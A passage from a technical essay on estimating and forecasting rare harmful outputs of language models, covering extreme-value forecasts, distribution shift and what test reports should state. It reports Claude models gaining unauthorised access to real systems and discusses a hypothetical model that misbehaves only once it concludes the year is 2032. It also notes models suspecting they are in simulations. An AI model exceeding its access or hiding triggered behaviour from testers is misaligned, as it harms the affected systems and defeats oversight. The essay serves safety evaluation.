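Known real failures can serve the same purpose. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of recorded runs for cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts and led the company to three incidents. It had left out a set of runs that also had internet access, and one of those contained a fourth. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents but nothing else as serious. Finding all four again makes the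 absence of other serious incidents more convincing, but four out of four is compatible with a recovery rate as low as 47%. All four also came from tests built by the same outside partner, so they are weak evidence of how well the scan would find other kinds of incident.

### Forecasting from the worst queries

A test with no failures can still contain useful information if the tester measures each query's μ instead of recording a single pass or fail. Jones and colleagues use the highest of these values to forecast how bad the worst query will be in a much larger deployment. Their method has four steps:

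1. Estimate μ for each of m test queries.
2. Convert each μ into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln μ), which rises as μ rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For the i-th highest, estimate the share S of all queries that would score at least as high as i/(m + 1).
4. Fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, to those ten points. The worst of n queries should lie near the point where S = 1/n, so extend the line to there and convert the score back into a probability.

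The last step amounts to

$$\psi_n = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a}, \qquad \mu_n = e^{-e^{-\psi_n}}.$$

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. The highest values from many distributions behave in one of three ways, and in one of these, named after Gumbel, the logarithm of S falls in a straight line.

Suppose a tester measures 1,000 queries. The highest μ is 10⁻⁴ (ψ = −2.22), the tenth highest is 10⁻⁶ (ψ = −2.63), and the eight between them lie on a straight line when ln S is plotted against ψ. ln S is about −6.91 for the highest and −4.61 for the tenth highest, so the line has slope a = −5.68 and intercept b = −19.5. For 100,000 queries, ln n is 11.5, so the predicted highest ψ is −1.41, which corresponds to μ = 0.017.

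| Number of queries | Forecast μ of the worst query |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |
| 1 million | 1 in 15 |

No query in the test failed more than once in 10,000 tries, and a tester who sampled one answer to each would almost certainly have seen no failure. Yet among 100,000 queries, one is forecast to fail about once in 60 tries. If the model answers each of the 100,000 queries once, the forecasts add up to about a 10% chance of at least one failure.

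The forecast depends heavily on a few queries. If the highest μ in the test had been 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻⁴, and the ten points had still fallen on a line, the forecast for 100,000 queries would have dropped from 1 in 60 to about 1 in 3,000.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. With four Claude models, they used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average (a factor of about 50). For comparison, they fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, which is the same as fitting a log-normal distribution to −ln μ. Its forecasts were off by 2.4 orders of magnitude on average (a factor of about 250).

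The Gumbel method's forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal fit. Underestimates matter more than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is. Increasing the number of test queries from 100 to 1,000 cut the Gumbel method's average error by 0.68 orders of magnitude, but cut the log-normal fit's by only 0.08, because that fit depends mostly on typical queries. About 72% of the Gumbel forecasts were within a factor of ten, so a minority of much larger errors must account for most of the average error.

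These experiments mostly used proxies for harm that take a single pass through the model to calculate: the probability that it would write one particular harmful sentence, or a key word within that sentence. These proxies leave out harmful answers that are worded differently. In a smaller experiment, the team sampled 100 to 500 answers to each query and counted those that contained the key word anywhere. The average forecasting error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, but this range was easier to forecast because it mostly excluded very rare outcomes. If μ is well below 1%, the key word will usually not appear in any of 100 answers.

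Angell and colleagues replaced the proxies with their importance-sampling estimates of μ for 7,725 rewordings of harmful requests. They used 30% of the rewordings to predict the worst case among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. But this is a mild test, because the predicted group was only a little over twice the size of the group used to predict it, and a random split puts rewordings of the same request in both.

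Forecasts for ordinary users' prompts have been less reliable. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied the method to real prompts marked as toxic and measured failure by the probability that an answer begins with an offensive word. They forecast from only 44 prompts at a time. All eleven models did worse than forecast at some deployment sizes. At the size where each model's forecast was furthest off, the typical underestimate ranged from a factor of 5 to 246, depending on the model.

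The forecast can go wrong in two ways. The tail may curve instead of following a straight line, or the test may lack a rare kind of query that appears in deployment. If a dangerous kind makes up 0.32% of queries, a test of 44 queries has an 87% chance of including none, while a deployment of 891 has a 94% chance of including at least one. If the test includes none, the fitted line describes only the safer queries, however well it fits them.

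### When future inputs differ from tested ones

Even a large test may not resemble the inputs that arrive later. Jones and colleagues drew their test and deployment queries from the same source and did not study what happens when the source changes. Even an innocuous rewording can greatly increase μ. Angell and colleagues tried 25 rewordings of the request to Phi-4 with an estimated μ of 5 × 10⁻¹², and the riskiest had a μ of 1.5 × 10⁻³, 300 million times higher.

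In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Jacob Hilton of ARC (2025) argues that the main reason to care about failures too rare to sample is that they can become common when the inputs change. Suppose a model always fails on one kind of input, which makes up one in a billion inputs today. A service with a million runs a day would have about one failure every three years. If that kind later made up 1% of inputs, the service would have 10,000 failures a day, even though the model had not changed. Parulekar and Liu note that people could cause such a shift deliberately with jailbreaks. It could also happen by accident, if a model has learned a goal that matches the intended one only on familiar inputs.

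Hilton's example is a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. Every test before then finds no failure, and the 3/N rule correctly bounds μ for inputs from before 2032. A tester could change the dates in newspaper articles to 2032, but a capable model might notice other details that don't fit. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* that recent models from several providers often say they suspect they are in a simulation.

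If the tester can bound how much the inputs will change, they can adjust the forecast to match. Schwarzer and Niekum show that if queries above any high score become at most ten times more common, the tester can make the forecast for ten times as many queries. In the worked example, this raises the worst μ from 1 in 60 to 1 in 15. But any such bound is hard to justify for a change nobody has foreseen. Schwarzer and Niekum also prove that two sets of inputs can be almost identical by the usual statistical measures and still have very different worst cases once the deployment is large enough.

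One reply is that optimisation can go beyond the tested distribution, since a search over inputs can try prompts that no user has written yet. The search still needs a range of possible inputs that includes the dangerous ones, and a score that rises as it gets closer to them. In the 2032 example, the model's answers might not change until every detail was convincing, which would leave the score flat until then.

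Hilton would widen the test distribution. Nobody knows who will be president in 2032, but a program can fill in the name and other details at random, so that a few combinations happen to be convincing. Such combinations may be far too rare to sample, so the method needs a way to estimate tiny probabilities. ARC suggests a distribution wide enough to give some probability, however small, to any input the model could receive in deployment.

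Access to the model's internals could help even if the tester never finds a convincing input. Suppose three neurons each check one detail, and the model misbehaves only when all three are active. A tester who found this mechanism could remove it, or estimate the chance of all three being active together. If each neuron is active on one input in 10,000, that chance is one in a trillion if they are independent, but one in 10,000 if they are always active together. The tester therefore has to find the neurons and also learn how they are related. Hilton accepts that a hidden trigger may be impossible to find efficiently unless someone points it out. So far, activation-based estimates have been tested only on very small models.

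Light retraining is another way to look for hidden behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that retraining a model on a small, fixed set of prompts and answers brought out hidden behaviours without anyone knowing what triggered them. The experiments were done in controlled settings, and nobody has yet compared the method properly with other auditing methods.

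### What a report should state

A report of an empty result should give enough detail for a reader to work out what it rules out:

- **N:** the number of random rollouts, the number of different inputs, and how many rollouts each input received.
- **Length:** the maximum number of tokens or steps, and how many rollouts reached it.
- **Decoding settings:** the temperature, any truncation such as top-p, and the exact version of the model.
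- **Judge error:** the share of known failures that the judge detects, its false-alarm rate, and how the tester measured both.
- **Search budget:** the method, the score, the number of attempts and steps, and the total compute in equivalent random rollouts.
- **Recovery rate:** how many planted failures the search found out of how many, how the tester planted them, how rare they were, and how random sampling did with the same compute.
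- **Population of inputs:** where the inputs came from, when, and what the tester left out.

For example, a developer might report one random rollout for each of 300,000 English prompts drawn from March's traffic, at temperature 1 with no truncation and at most 2,000 tokens. The judge catches 90% of known failures and flagged none of these answers. The average μ for that traffic is therefore below 1.1 in 100,000, with 95% confidence. The developer also ran 200 gradient searches, using as much compute as 32,000 rollouts, and found nothing. With the same compute, the search recovered 17 of 20 planted failures with μ near 10⁻⁷, while random sampling recovered none. The search result is therefore evidence against failures like the planted ones, though the true recovery rate could be as low as 66%. Neither result covers prompts in other languages, conversations longer than 2,000 tokens or new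 kinds of prompts that users send in April.
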